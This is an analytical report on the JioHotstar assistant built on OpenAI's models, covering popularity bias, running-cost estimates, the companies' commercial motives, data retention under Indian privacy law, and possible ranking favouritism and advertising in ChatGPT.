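A language model may recommend famous titles too often, a tendency researchers call popularity bias. The model learns from text, and people write far more about hit films than obscure ones, so it is more likely to name a famous title when several fit a request. This bias would undermine JioStar's claim that the assistant uncovers hidden programmes.

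Netflix's GenRec paper reports this bias towards globally popular titles, which is a particular concern for JioHotstar. A film can be a hit in Maharashtra and barely appear in text on the internet, which is mostly in English, so a model might not recommend it even when a viewer asks for a Marathi film.

Popular titles can be good suggestions. Many are popular because people enjoy them, and a new customer may want to start with the hits. But recommending a famous title is a problem when it takes the place of a better match.

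Suppose a service ranks titles by adding a bonus for popularity to a score for how well each one fits the request:

total = fit + (weight × popularity)

Suppose a famous comedy has a fit of 0.90 and a popularity of 1.0, while a little-known Marathi comedy has a fit of 0.93 and a popularity of 0.2. If each film's score is its fit plus 0.1 times its popularity, the famous film ranks first, by 1.00 to 0.95, despite being the worse match. The Marathi film ranks first only if the weight on popularity is below 0.0375.

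The bias can reinforce itself. The famous film gets more plays because it is at the top of the list, and software that learns from those plays then scores it even higher. The Marathi film gets too few plays for the software to learn that people who ask for it enjoy it.

Grounding should help because the model then chooses from titles that match the request instead of the ones it has memorized best. But little-known titles may have sparse catalogue descriptions, which would make them harder to find. JAMS could reduce this disadvantage if it describes an obscure film as fully as a hit.

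The ranking software can also give popularity less weight or reserve a place or two for less-watched titles that fit well. Like GenRec, it could favour titles that lead people to explore more of the catalogue. Viewers can help by asking for something "less well known", provided the catalogue records include popularity.

To measure the bias, JioStar could compare how often the most-watched 1% of titles appear in the assistant's suggestions and on the home screen. If they made up 60% of the suggestions and 40% of the home screen, the assistant would be narrowing what people see. JioStar should make this comparison separately for each language, because a good result in Hindi could hide a poor one in Marathi or Malayalam. It would also need to check that viewers finish the lesser-known titles, since an assistant could easily score well on this measure by suggesting obscure films that nobody wants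 to watch.

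## What does each company gain, and what does it cost?

JioStar wants the assistant to keep viewers coming back and lead them to more of its library. Separately, it is trying to earn money from what people buy while they watch. OpenAI gains a paying customer and exposure for the ChatGPT name to one of the world's largest streaming audiences. At OpenAI's list prices from November 2026, running the assistant might cost about $70,000 to $1.7 million a month, depending mostly on which model it uses. The price in JioStar's contract is unknown.

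### Keeping viewers after the cricket ends

JioHotstar's audience shrinks when the IPL ends. It averaged 530 million monthly users from April to June 2026, when the tournament was on, according to Outlook Business. From July to September, the average fell 17% to 440 million, according to Business Standard's October 2026 report on JioStar's results. That was still 10% more than a year earlier.

Some cricket fans might stay if an assistant led them to a drama series or another sport. According to AdTech Today, JioStar's sports chief, Ishan Chatterjee, said the company already steers people who come for cricket towards less popular sports. Kabaddi, a contact sport that JioStar has promoted for a decade, drew well over 300 million viewers last season.

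Retention affects both of JioStar's main sources of income, because subscribers who can't find anything to watch may not renew, and people who watch less see fewer ads. JioStar has already paid for most of its 300,000-hour library, so streaming an old series to one more person costs very little, and helping people find that series should be cheaper than making a new one.

### Shopping as a third source of revenue

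JioStar's executives want commerce to become a third source of revenue alongside advertising and subscriptions, according to Particle News' *jiostar pushes ai and live commerce*.

In the largest example, viewers in about 690 Indian cities can order food from the delivery company Swiggy during live cricket or film premieres, according to Angel One. They can choose a meal, pay and track the delivery without leaving JioHotstar. Chatterjee said an IPL match typically runs from 7 p.m. to 10 or 10:30 p.m., when people want dinner but don't want to be in the kitchen.

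JioStar has also tested letting viewers of the MTV reality show *Splitsvilla* buy outfits from the show. Business Standard reported that by September, the company had extended its shopping features from cricket to Wimbledon, the US Open and the Premier League.

JioStar does not appear to have disclosed what it earns from any of this, or whether Swiggy pays a commission on each order, a fixed fee or both.

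Chatterjee said the OpenAI partnership came from "the same insight" as the Swiggy one. He argued that attention spans are falling, so a service should let people do more without leaving it. He also expects the assistant to become more "agentic", meaning able to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. His example was about finding information, and JioStar doesn't seem to have announced voice ordering, though ordering dinner by voice would be an obvious next step.

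### The 2026 results

Reliance's media business made a net profit of ₹3,434 crore on revenue of ₹34,917 crore (about $3.7 billion) in the year to March 2026. Business Today's *RIL AGM 2026* (2026) gave these as JioStar's results, but according to Free Press Journal they also include the film studio Jio Studios and the news company Network18. Free Press Journal separately reported that JioStar alone made ₹3,145 crore and that its revenue rose 46.5%.

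The merger makes growth hard to judge. Reliance counted JioStar in the previous year's media results only from 14 November 2024, the day the deal closed, according to Reliance Industries' *Management Discussion and Analysis*. Year-on-year growth therefore compares twelve months of JioStar with about four and a half. The merger may also have inflated JioStar's own 46.5% figure.

In the latest results, for July to September 2026, JioStar's profit fell 13.2% from a year earlier to ₹1,147 crore, even though gross revenue rose 9.8% to ₹7,944 crore. The company credited the extra revenue to subscriptions and digital advertising.

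No published source appears to link any revenue to the assistant. Time spent watching entertainment on JioHotstar grew by more than 15% that quarter, but the company attributed this to strong performance in Hindi and regional markets. The assistant might have contributed a little, but nobody outside JioStar could tell whether it did.

### An estimate of the running cost

OpenAI's public prices allow a rough estimate of what the assistant costs to run. OpenAI charges per token, and output tokens (the model's reply) cost more than input tokens (the viewer's request and the instructions and catalogue records that JioHotstar sends with it).

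Suppose JioHotstar has 500 million monthly users, 2% of them use the assistant, and each of those makes five requests a month. Suppose also that a request takes 2,500 input tokens and 300 output tokens. The monthly totals are:

500 million × 2% × 5 = 50 million requests

50 million × 2,500 = 125 billion input tokens

50 million × 300 = 15 billion output tokens

Only the 500 million comes from JioStar, and it is a little high for the most recent quarter. The other numbers are guesses.

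According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list from November 2026, the large model GPT-6.2 Astra costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. The small model GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50, according to a version of the list that OpenAI published earlier that month. The monthly cost would be:

Astra: (125,000 × $8) + (15,000 × $40) = $1.6 million

Luna: (125,000 × $0.10) + (15,000 × $0.50) = $20,000

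Transcribing spoken requests adds a separate cost. If viewers speak 60% of their requests and take six seconds each time, JioHotstar has to transcribe 3 million minutes a month. OpenAI's live transcription costs $0.017 a minute, or $51,000 a month. A cheaper model, not sold for live use, costs $0.0045 a minute, or $13,500 a month. Live transcription would cost more than answering the requests with Luna.

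An assistant that replied aloud would cost much more. OpenAI charges $0.05 a minute for GPT-Live, which holds spoken conversations, and bills separately for the model behind it. If each spoken request kept a session open for 30 seconds, GPT-Live alone would cost $750,000 a month. JioHotstar may not need spoken replies, since its assistant answers with a list of titles on screen.

The table shows what happens to the cost of the language model, without speech, when one assumption changes.

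| Change | Monthly cost with Astra | Monthly cost with Luna |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.6 million | $20,000 |
| 440 million monthly users, not 500 million | $1.4 million | $17,600 |
| 10% use the assistant, not 2% | $8 million | $100,000 |
| Ten requests each, not five | $3.2 million | $40,000 |
| 10,000 input tokens per request, not 2,500 | $4.6 million | $57,500 |
| 1,500 output tokens per request, not 300 | $4 million | $50,000 |

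The choice of model matters most, because Astra costs 80 times as much as Luna. With five times as many users, Luna would still cost a sixteenth of the original estimate for Astra. JioHotstar could also send one request in ten to Astra and the rest to Luna, which would cost $178,000 a month.

After the choice of model, the biggest unknown in the cost is how many people use the assistant. The token estimates matter less but could easily be wrong. Many models generate hidden reasoning before they reply, and OpenAI charges for it as output. A question about a live match needs at least two calls to the model, which adds input tokens.

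Some of the input would be much cheaper than the estimate assumes. JioHotstar probably sends the same instructions with every request, and OpenAI charges 95% less for Astra input that it has recently processed and stored. If 1,500 of the 2,500 input tokens were the same each time, the bill for Astra would fall from $1.6 million to about $1.03 million, plus a small charge for storing the shared text.

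OpenAI's faster Ultrafast service costs three times Astra's standard price, rising to six times in March 2027. JioStar might pay for it during big matches, when a slow answer is nearly useless, and use the standard service for film requests.

List prices also change quickly. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, its small model at the time, by about 80%, to $0.20 for input and $1.20 for output, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). The same 50 million requests would have cost about $215,000 on that model before the cut and $43,000 after it, compared with $20,000 on GPT-6 Luna in November. Axios reported that cheap Chinese models were adding to the pressure on OpenAI's prices.

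### Can JioStar afford it?

JioStar can afford the assistant on any of these estimates, but a large model would need to bring in noticeable revenue to justify its cost. At about ₹94 to the dollar, Astra with live transcription would cost ₹47 crore a quarter, or about 4% of JioStar's profit from July to September. Luna with live transcription would cost about ₹2 crore, or less than 0.2%.

For each of the 10 million users in this estimate, the assistant costs about ₹16 a month with Astra and ₹0.70 with Luna. If JioStar earns ₹20 from each Swiggy order (the real figure is unpublished), the assistant would have to lead to one extra order a month for every 30 users to cover Luna's cost. Covering Astra's cost would take about three extra orders a month for every four users, which seems very unlikely. The rest would have to come from subscribers who stay longer or people who watch more ads.

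These figures leave out the cost of JioStar's engineers, its own search servers and any sports data it buys. The contract price could also be quite different from the list price, because large customers often negotiate discounts and OpenAI might have accepted less in return for having its icon in the app.

### What does OpenAI gain?

OpenAI probably didn't make the deal mainly for API income. Even with Astra, the original estimate comes to about $20 million a year, which is modest for a company whose products reach more than 1.2 billion people a week. Vijaye Raji, OpenAI's technology chief for applications, gave that weekly figure in Business Standard's *India is shaping how OpenAI builds products, says CTO Vijaye Raji* (2026).

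India matters more to OpenAI than that sum suggests. The country had over 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in February 2026, according to OpenAI, and Raji said in October that the number of users there had doubled in a year. Much of OpenAI's growth comes from India, and the company is considering a separate version of its products for the country, designed more for voice, Android phones and unreliable internet connections.

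OpenAI may gain few ChatGPT users directly from JioHotstar. If one in ten of the 10 million people in the estimate took up ChatGPT, that would add at most 1 million users to the more than 100 million in India, and many of them probably use it already. But far more people see the ChatGPT icon than tap it, so the exposure could still be worth something to OpenAI.

OpenAI can also use JioHotstar as an example when selling to other customers. Raji cited it when describing what companies build with OpenAI's APIs, saying it uses voice-based AI to answer questions about specific overs (sets of six deliveries) in cricket matches. A bank or an airline considering a voice assistant might find this example more persuasive than a demonstration.

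Reaching Indians is easier than earning money from them. OpenAI launched its low-cost Go subscription in India before other countries, and Raji said advertising can help pay for the free version. A film studio might pay to reach someone who is asking ChatGPT what to watch, so recommendations could bring OpenAI advertising revenue, apart from any API fees. OpenAI has not said that it plans to sell ads around JioHotstar titles.

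### OpenAI for India and the Tata partnership

The JioHotstar deal is a small part of OpenAI's business in India. OpenAI for India, the programme it launched on 18 February, centres on the Tata Group, one of the country's largest conglomerates.

Under that agreement, OpenAI will be the first customer of HyperVault, a data centre business owned by Tata Consultancy Services (TCS). OpenAI will start with 100 megawatts of capacity and could expand to 1 gigawatt. Tata also plans to give ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, to hundreds of thousands of TCS employees. The programme includes more than 100,000 ChatGPT licences for universities and other institutions. OpenAI already had an office in New Delhi and promised new ones in Mumbai and Bengaluru. By October it had all three, according to Raji.

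In September, HyperVault said it had secured 264 acres in Hyderabad for a data centre campus of up to 1 gigawatt, according to The Pioneer's *TCS’s HyperVault to build Rs 70,000 Cr AI data centre in Hyderabad* (2026). HyperVault and its partners expect to invest up to ₹70,000 crore, or $7.4 billion according to Stan's *TCS commits $7.4B to a one-gigawatt AI campus in Hyderabad* (2026). They will build in phases as customers need the space, so the capacity and investment figures are upper limits. The campus's maximum capacity matches the maximum in OpenAI's agreement, but The Pioneer's article doesn't name OpenAI as a customer.

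OpenAI said that running its models in data centres in India would reduce delays, which could eventually help JioHotstar's viewers. It has not said whether JioHotstar's requests will go there. OpenAI charges 10% more when a customer requires it to process data in a particular region, which would add $160,000 a month to the Astra estimate.

### Reliance also works with Google and Meta

Reliance also works with Meta and Google on AI. Both companies bought stakes in Jio Platforms, Reliance's telecoms and digital business, in 2020. In August 2025, Reliance and Meta announced a joint venture to sell AI tools based on Meta's Llama models to businesses. Two months later, Reliance and Google began offering eligible Jio customers 18 months of a paid plan for Gemini, a direct competitor to ChatGPT, at no extra charge.

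OpenAI had wanted a bigger role than the JioHotstar deal gave it. Before the deal, its executives spoke several times with Reliance about a product and sales partnership in which Reliance businesses such as Jio would distribute or sell OpenAI's products, possibly including ChatGPT, according to The Information. A Meta employee told the publication that Meta also wanted to work with Reliance on AI.

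The February announcement was much narrower than this. It put ChatGPT's name in a streaming app but did not involve Jio selling ChatGPT. Jio had 542.4 million subscribers by September 2026, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Jio Platforms reports 13.7% rise in Q2 FY27 profit*, and Google already has an offer for many of them.

Reliance continues to add partners. On 2 December 2026, Jio Platforms and the consulting company Accenture announced a $480 million joint venture to develop AI software for businesses, according to *Jio Joins Forces With Accenture To Launch Rs 4500 Crore AI Venture* (Ghosh, 2026). Angel One reported that JioStar's planned AI production studio will use models from several providers.

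All of this makes it very unlikely that Reliance promised to use only OpenAI's technology. OpenAI isn't working only with JioHotstar either, since Netflix has tested search built on OpenAI's models. The contract could still include a narrower promise, though neither company has disclosed one. For example, JioHotstar might have agreed not to offer a second chatbot in its app, or OpenAI might have agreed not to build the same feature for another Indian streaming service.

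JioStar probably negotiated from a strong position. It has an audience that OpenAI wants, and it could credibly have gone to Google, whose Gemini has done better than OpenAI's models in tests of spoken Hindi. OpenAI could offer a well-known brand, since over 100 million Indians already used ChatGPT every week.

The ChatGPT brand also makes OpenAI harder to replace. If JioHotstar switched the assistant to Gemini, it could no longer use the ChatGPT icon and would have to rename the feature and explain the change to viewers. This gives OpenAI some protection when the contract comes up for renewal.

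### What if viewers start in ChatGPT?

JioStar might regret the links from ChatGPT if viewers get used to asking ChatGPT what to watch before they open JioHotstar. On JioHotstar's home screen, the company can promote its new shows and choose what people see. In ChatGPT, OpenAI's software selects the titles, and a Netflix series could appear above one from JioHotstar. JioStar would also learn less from viewers' requests.

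Other Indian companies face a similar decision. AI agents that choose and buy things for people could force online shops, travel platforms and insurance platforms to rethink how they set prices and deal with customers, according to Business Standard's *AI is shopping for you now* (2026). The beauty retailer Nykaa nevertheless decided to bring its products into ChatGPT, and its shares rose after it announced the move in June, according to India Blooms' *Nykaa shares rally after OpenAI partnership; beauty giant brings shopping to ChatGPT* (2026).

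A streaming service has an advantage over a shop because people still have to open JioHotstar to watch the programme, so JioStar keeps the subscription and the ads shown during the programme. The links could also bring in people who had forgotten about JioHotstar or didn't know it had a particular film. They might be especially useful in the UK, Canada and Singapore, where JioStar relaunched its existing service under the JioHotstar name only in September.

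Whether JioStar comes out ahead depends on how many of the visits are really new. Suppose 100 visits start from ChatGPT links, and 20 of them are from people who wouldn't otherwise have opened JioHotstar. Each new visit is worth ₹5. The other 80 people would have come anyway, but they skip the home screen, which costs JioStar ₹1 each in lost promotion:

(20 × ₹5) − (80 × ₹1) = ₹20 gain

If only ten of the visits were new, JioStar would lose ₹40. ChatGPT could also send some of JioStar's regular viewers elsewhere. Losing five of them, at ₹5 each, would turn the ₹20 gain into a ₹5 loss. JioStar can count the people who arrive from ChatGPT but not those who ask ChatGPT for a film and go to Netflix, so its records would overstate what it gains from the links.

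ChatGPT is fairly unlikely to steer live cricket viewers away from JioHotstar. Anyone who wants to stream an IPL match in India has to use JioHotstar, and the television broadcast is on JioStar's own Star Sports channels. ChatGPT could more easily steer away people looking for romantic comedies, because every streaming service has plenty of them.

JioStar is probably right to want its titles in ChatGPT, because refusing to supply links wouldn't remove the risk. People can ask ChatGPT what to watch either way, and without good links they may be more likely to end up on another service.

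The assistant in JioHotstar's own app should help, since it gives viewers a reason to ask there instead of in ChatGPT. But it carries another company's name and sometimes directs viewers to "Continue on ChatGPT". Viewers who like it may conclude that ChatGPT is good at finding films and go there directly next time. JioStar could reduce this risk by putting its own name on the assistant, though it would give up a brand that many viewers already know.

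## What happens to viewers' words, and who can influence the answers?

OpenAI doesn't train its models on requests to the assistant unless JioStar opts in, and it typically keeps those requests for about 30 days or less. What JioStar keeps is less clear. Most of the duties in India's new data protection law don't start until May 2027. There is no published evidence that either company sells places in the answers, but neither has explained its rankings well enough to rule out favouritism.

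### Following one request

When a viewer speaks a request, such as the earlier one about visiting parents, the app records the words if it has permission to use the microphone. A speech model then turns the recording into text.

Because the assistant uses OpenAI's API, the text of viewers' requests almost certainly goes to OpenAI. Voice recordings may go there too, or JioStar may use another company's speech model and send OpenAI only the transcripts. JioStar did not discuss data handling in its February release.

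It is also unclear whether OpenAI receives viewing history. Deccan Herald's *JioHotstar to bring ChatGPT AI-powered conversational feature in streaming app* reports that the assistant will study users' behaviour and learn what they like. JioHotstar could keep the history on its own servers and use it to rank titles there, with OpenAI's model only interpreting the request. But if JioHotstar includes the account's recent viewing in the prompt, OpenAI receives that too.

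How long OpenAI keeps the data depends on which part of the API JioStar uses. The table gives the standard periods under OpenAI's policy as of November 2026. Misuse logs, which help OpenAI detect abuse of its models, can include requests and replies.

| OpenAI service | Misuse logs | Other storage |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription of a recording | None | None |
| Realtime speech | Up to 30 days | None |
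| Responses (text requests and replies) | Up to 30 days | At least 30 days, unless the developer turns it off |
| Conversations (saved chats) | Until deleted | Until deleted |

OpenAI would therefore keep no copy of a recording sent to the transcription service, but the same words in a saved conversation could stay there until JioStar deleted them. JioStar could apply for Zero Data Retention, which keeps customers' content out of the misuse logs and turns off the default storage in Responses, but doesn't stop Conversations from saving chats. JioStar has not said which services it uses or whether it has Zero Data Retention.

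OpenAI can keep logs longer if the law requires it. In 2025, a US court order in a lawsuit by The New York Times made OpenAI retain API content that it would normally delete. That order no longer applies to new data, but another court could issue a similar one.

The data may also leave India. OpenAI lets approved customers store their content in India, but as of November it did not offer to process it only there. A request from Mumbai could therefore go to a server abroad even if JioStar had chosen to store its data in India.

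OpenAI has not trained its models on API data by default since March 2023. JioStar, as OpenAI's customer, decides whether to opt in, not the viewer. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, API customers can share data by, for example, submitting feedback through its developer tools. JioHotstar's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons also collect feedback, but it isn't clear whether JioStar passes any of it to OpenAI. OpenAI's policy also doesn't prevent JioStar from using viewers' requests to improve its own software.

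### What JioHotstar keeps

JioHotstar declared in its App Store privacy label in April 2026 that it may collect search history, "user content" and usage data and link them to a person's identity. Apple's "user content" category can include audio, but the label doesn't show whether JioHotstar stores recordings from the assistant. JioHotstar also listed usage data, but not search history or user content, among the data it may use to track people across other companies' apps and websites.

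Before the merger, Disney+ Hotstar's *Privacy Notice* (2022) allowed the company to share personal information with technology suppliers, but only so that they could provide their services. The company could also send information abroad. It kept the viewing history it used for marketing profiles for 12 months in the UK and, elsewhere, for "the maximum period allowed by law". Users who asked the company to erase their information lost their subscription without a refund.

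JioStar may have changed any of these terms since, so viewers can check the privacy policy linked from the app. They may need to check it more than once, because JioStar's *Bigg Boss* voting terms from August 2026 allow the company to amend its privacy policy without prior notice.

Viewers who tap "Continue on ChatGPT", the prompt that Business Today saw when the assistant couldn't handle a request, move to OpenAI's consumer product. OpenAI may train on their chats there unless they turn this off in the settings or use a temporary chat. If a viewer makes the request about visiting parents and then repeats it in ChatGPT, OpenAI could be allowed to train on it, even though the API policy would have protected the same words in JioHotstar's assistant.

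### Why a sentence reveals more than a keyword

JioHotstar learns very little about a person from a search for "family comedy". The request about visiting parents suggests that the viewer is an adult who lives apart from their parents and currently has guests. If the viewer adds that the parents prefer Marathi, the service also learns something about the family's background.

Follow-up requests can be much more sensitive. A viewer might say, "Nothing set in a hospital. My father has just had surgery," which gives the service health information about someone who may never have opened the app. A recording could also capture the viewer's accent and other people talking in the room.

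The assistant does need some of these details to give a good answer, and viewers choose what to tell it. JioHotstar could also learn a lot about a household from months of viewing history, including its languages and whether it has young children. But viewing history rarely shows why someone chose a film, while the viewer's explanation does. People may explain more than they intended because the assistant seems like someone to talk to.

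JioStar could reduce the risk without making the suggestions worse by deleting the viewer's sentence when the conversation ends. Once the language model has turned the sentence into instructions such as "light, suitable for two generations, little violence", the original wording is needed only if the viewer refines the request.

### Using conversations as audience research

JioStar has a reason to keep at least some of the requests. According to Angel One's summary of a July 2026 Bloomberg report, the company said conversations could give it insight into what audiences want, even when viewers don't know a programme's title. In its own conclusion, Angel One went further and said JioStar was already using the feature this way. The more cautious wording is probably the safer guide to JioStar's position.

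Viewers' requests could be valuable because viewing figures can't measure demand for programmes that don't exist. Suppose 20,000 people ask for a recent Marathi thriller and only 2,000 start one of the suggestions. The other 18,000 requests may point to a gap in the catalogue. They could also mean the assistant made poor suggestions, so JioStar would need to check what the assistant had offered before commissioning a series.

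The requests would also be a skewed sample. If the assistant works best in Hindi and English, people who prefer Marathi or Malayalam will use it less, and JioStar could underestimate demand for content in the languages where its catalogue is smallest.

JioStar would not need to know who made each request for this kind of research. It could count requests by language, genre and month and discard the account details, but it does not appear to have said whether it does. In its terms for an in-app poll, JioHotstar reserved the right to use participation data for research and development, including studying how people responded to the poll's features. That permission does not extend to the assistant, but it shows that the company already treats interactive features as a source of research data.

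### What Indian law requires

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 places most duties on the company that decides why and how to use personal data. For the assistant, this is almost certainly JioStar. OpenAI is probably a "data processor", a company that handles data on another's behalf. JioStar must have a contract with its processors and is responsible for the processing they do for it.

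The Act requires a plain-language notice that states what data a company wants and why. Consent must be specific, informed and given through a clear action, and it covers only the data needed for the stated purpose. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. A company can also use data that someone volunteers for a stated purpose, unless that person objects. This might cover a spoken request for a suggestion, but it would be hard to apply to targeted advertising. The Act exempts some research and statistics, though it is unclear whether commercial audience research would qualify.

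A child is anyone under 18. Companies need verifiable consent from a parent before they process a child's data, and they generally can't track children's behaviour or target ads at them. The maximum penalty for breaking these rules is ₹200 crore (about $21 million), roughly 17% of JioStar's profit from July to September 2026.

Almost none of this is enforceable yet. Delhi government's *Phased Implementation under Rule 1(2) of the Digital Personal Data Protection Rules* sets out three stages:

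- The rules that set up the Data Protection Board, the new regulator, took effect in November 2025.
- The rules for consent managers, registered services through which people can give and withdraw consent, took effect in November 2026.
- The duties on notice, consent, security, erasure, children and processors take effect on 14 May 2027. (The law firm behind Hogan Lovells' *India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act 2023 brought into force* gives 13 May.)

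As of December 2026, viewers can't yet use the Act to make JioStar explain or erase the data it holds about them. Rules from 2011 still apply, but their strictest consent requirement covers sensitive data such as passwords, health records and biometrics, so it wouldn't apply to most requests for a film.

Under the new rules, JioStar may have to keep certain records even if a viewer wants them deleted. According to Mondaq's *Operationalising India's Data Protection Regime*, the rules require companies to keep some personal and traffic data for a year.

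JioStar has started to prepare. Its *Privacy Notice for Digital Auditions* explains the rights of people who apply to appear on one programme and gives an address for its data protection officer. JioStar doesn't appear to have published a similar notice for the assistant. Its *Bigg Boss* voting terms treat voting as acceptance of the whole privacy policy. Taking the same approach to the assistant after May 2027 would be hard to reconcile with the Act's requirement for specific and informed consent.

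### A family sharing one television

The law relies on companies being able to tell whose data they have, which is hard when a family shares an account. For example, a mother might pay for JioHotstar and accept its terms. If her 15-year-old son then uses her phone to ask the assistant for a horror film, and her visiting father asks for an old Hindi musical, JioHotstar may record both requests as hers.

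The mother's consent doesn't automatically cover her father. He arguably volunteered his request, but only if he knew what the service would use it for, and he probably never saw a notice. A short message on the assistant's screen would help more than a policy the mother accepted months earlier.

The son's request is a bigger problem. JioHotstar's App Store age rating is 13+, so the app is open to teenagers whom the Act counts as children. The mother could give parental consent, but the restrictions on tracking would still matter if JioHotstar used his requests to build a profile. JioHotstar could try to guess a speaker's age from their voice, but it would have to analyse everyone's voice more closely and would sometimes guess wrong. A separate profile for each child is a better solution, though children don't always use the right one.

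Another risk is that the mother might discover what her son or father had asked for, if the app showed past requests or based its home screen on them. JioStar could let people make a request without saving it and delete individual requests without closing the account. These options would be more useful if the assistant came to televisions, where everyone in the room can see the screen.

### Does the assistant favour JioStar's own programmes?

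JioStar controls the catalogue and probably the ranking, so it could easily rank its own shows higher. It could also let a film studio pay for a higher position. No published evidence shows that it does either, but it has not published its ranking rules.

The strongest reply is that streaming services have always done this. JioHotstar chooses the banners and rows on its home screen, and few viewers would expect them to be neutral. Anyone who distrusts the assistant's suggestions can still browse the existing menus. JioStar would also lose out if the assistant kept recommending programmes people didn't enjoy.

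A suggestion in a conversation differs from a banner because the viewer has described a need and the assistant presents its answer as the best match. The list of suggestions is also shorter than a home screen, so one promoted title takes up 20% of five suggestions, compared with 2% of 50 posters.

India's consumer protection regulator issued guidelines in 2023 that prohibit ads disguised as other content. An unlabelled paid suggestion would probably break them. It is less clear that they would apply if JioStar gave its own series a small, unpaid advantage. A label such as "JioHotstar original" would at least let viewers judge for themselves.

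### Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began showing ads in India in late August 2026 to logged-in adults on ChatGPT's Free and Go plans, and more than 50 brands were due to take part in the first week, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads To India* (2026). Days later, OpenAI let advertisers in India buy ads directly through its website. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that its ads worldwide were earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

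These ads are meant to run in ChatGPT, so they shouldn't appear in JioHotstar's assistant. But they could appear below the answer when someone asks ChatGPT to recommend a film, and JioStar could buy them to promote its own series.

OpenAI chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past interactions with ads, according to *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, its account of the early trial. A person who told ChatGPT that their parents were visiting might therefore see a related ad in a later conversation. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI is bringing ads to ChatGPT in India* (2026) reports that users can control this personalisation, clear their advertising data and hide individual ads.

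OpenAI also labels ads and places them apart from the answer, and says advertisers can't shape or rank what ChatGPT recommends. Gupta (2026) reports in *ChatGPT to run ads in India for users of Free, Go tiers* that advertisers don't receive users' chats or personal details, and that ads won't appear beside sensitive topics such as health and politics. If OpenAI keeps these promises, a labelled ad for a film is less worrying than a hidden boost within the answer. But these are the company's own assurances, and outsiders can check the labels much more easily than the ranking.

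### Does ChatGPT favour JioHotstar's links?

OpenAI's promise about ads doesn't clearly cover partners. JioStar did not say in February whether the promised links to JioHotstar titles would rank above links to Netflix or another service, or whether either company would pay for them.

A place in ChatGPT's answer may be worth more than an ad. Tiwari (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads in India*, notes that ChatGPT can make its recommendation before the user sees any sponsored message. The user may therefore tap a JioHotstar link before an ad for a rival film appears.

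ChatGPT could also favour JioHotstar without anyone intending it. If JioStar supplies an accurate, up-to-date catalogue and a smaller service doesn't, ChatGPT can recommend JioHotstar's titles more easily. Users benefit from links that work, but the smaller service loses viewers even when it has a better film.

The best defence of the partnership is that many Indian users would want these links anyway, because JioHotstar has a large library and exclusive rights to stream the IPL. OpenAI also has good reason to protect people's trust in ChatGPT. Neither point would justify hiding a payment. If JioStar paid for a better position, the rules on disguised advertisements would probably require a label. If it paid nothing, OpenAI may have no clear duty to mention the partnership, though a short note beside the link would be easy to add.

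Once the links are working, outsiders could test whether ChatGPT favours JioHotstar. They could pick 100 films available on both JioHotstar and a rival, ask ChatGPT where to watch each one from new accounts in India, and record which service it names first. If it named JioHotstar first 80 times, that would show a skew towards JioHotstar but not the cause. Repeating the test with films from a service that gives OpenAI equally good catalogue data, but has no partnership, would help separate favouritism from the effect of better data.
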